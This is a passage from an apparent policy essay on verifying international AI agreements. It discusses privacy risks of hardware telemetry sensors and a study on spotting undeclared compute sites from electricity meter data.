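Operators also have good reason to worry about confidentiality. Researchers have recovered private text and personal details from physical signals, so readings can be harmful even when they contain no text. Rahman and Tajdari call their telemetry privacy-preserving because it contains no code, weights or training data, but that doesn't rule out such leaks. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* recommends vetting sensors extensively and constraining what they can do. A probe that takes 10 million readings a second probably collects far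 more than an inspector needs. Classification still worked with far fewer readings, so inspectors could limit how fast the sensors record.

These methods also cover only the chips that inspectors know about. In *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, Parshall (2026) asks whether electricity data could reveal undeclared sites. A site with 16 H100 chips, the smallest that Parshall considers, would draw about 26 kW including cooling, as much as 20 average American homes. It would run day and night, so it would stand out if it had its own electricity meter. If it shared a meter with a large business, it would be hard to spot, and inspectors would have to visit possible hosts in person. In many of Parshall's scenarios, this would take roughly 30,000 visits, about as many as the US workplace-safety regulator makes each year. Collecting the meter data also raises legal and privacy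 questions, which Parshall leaves open.
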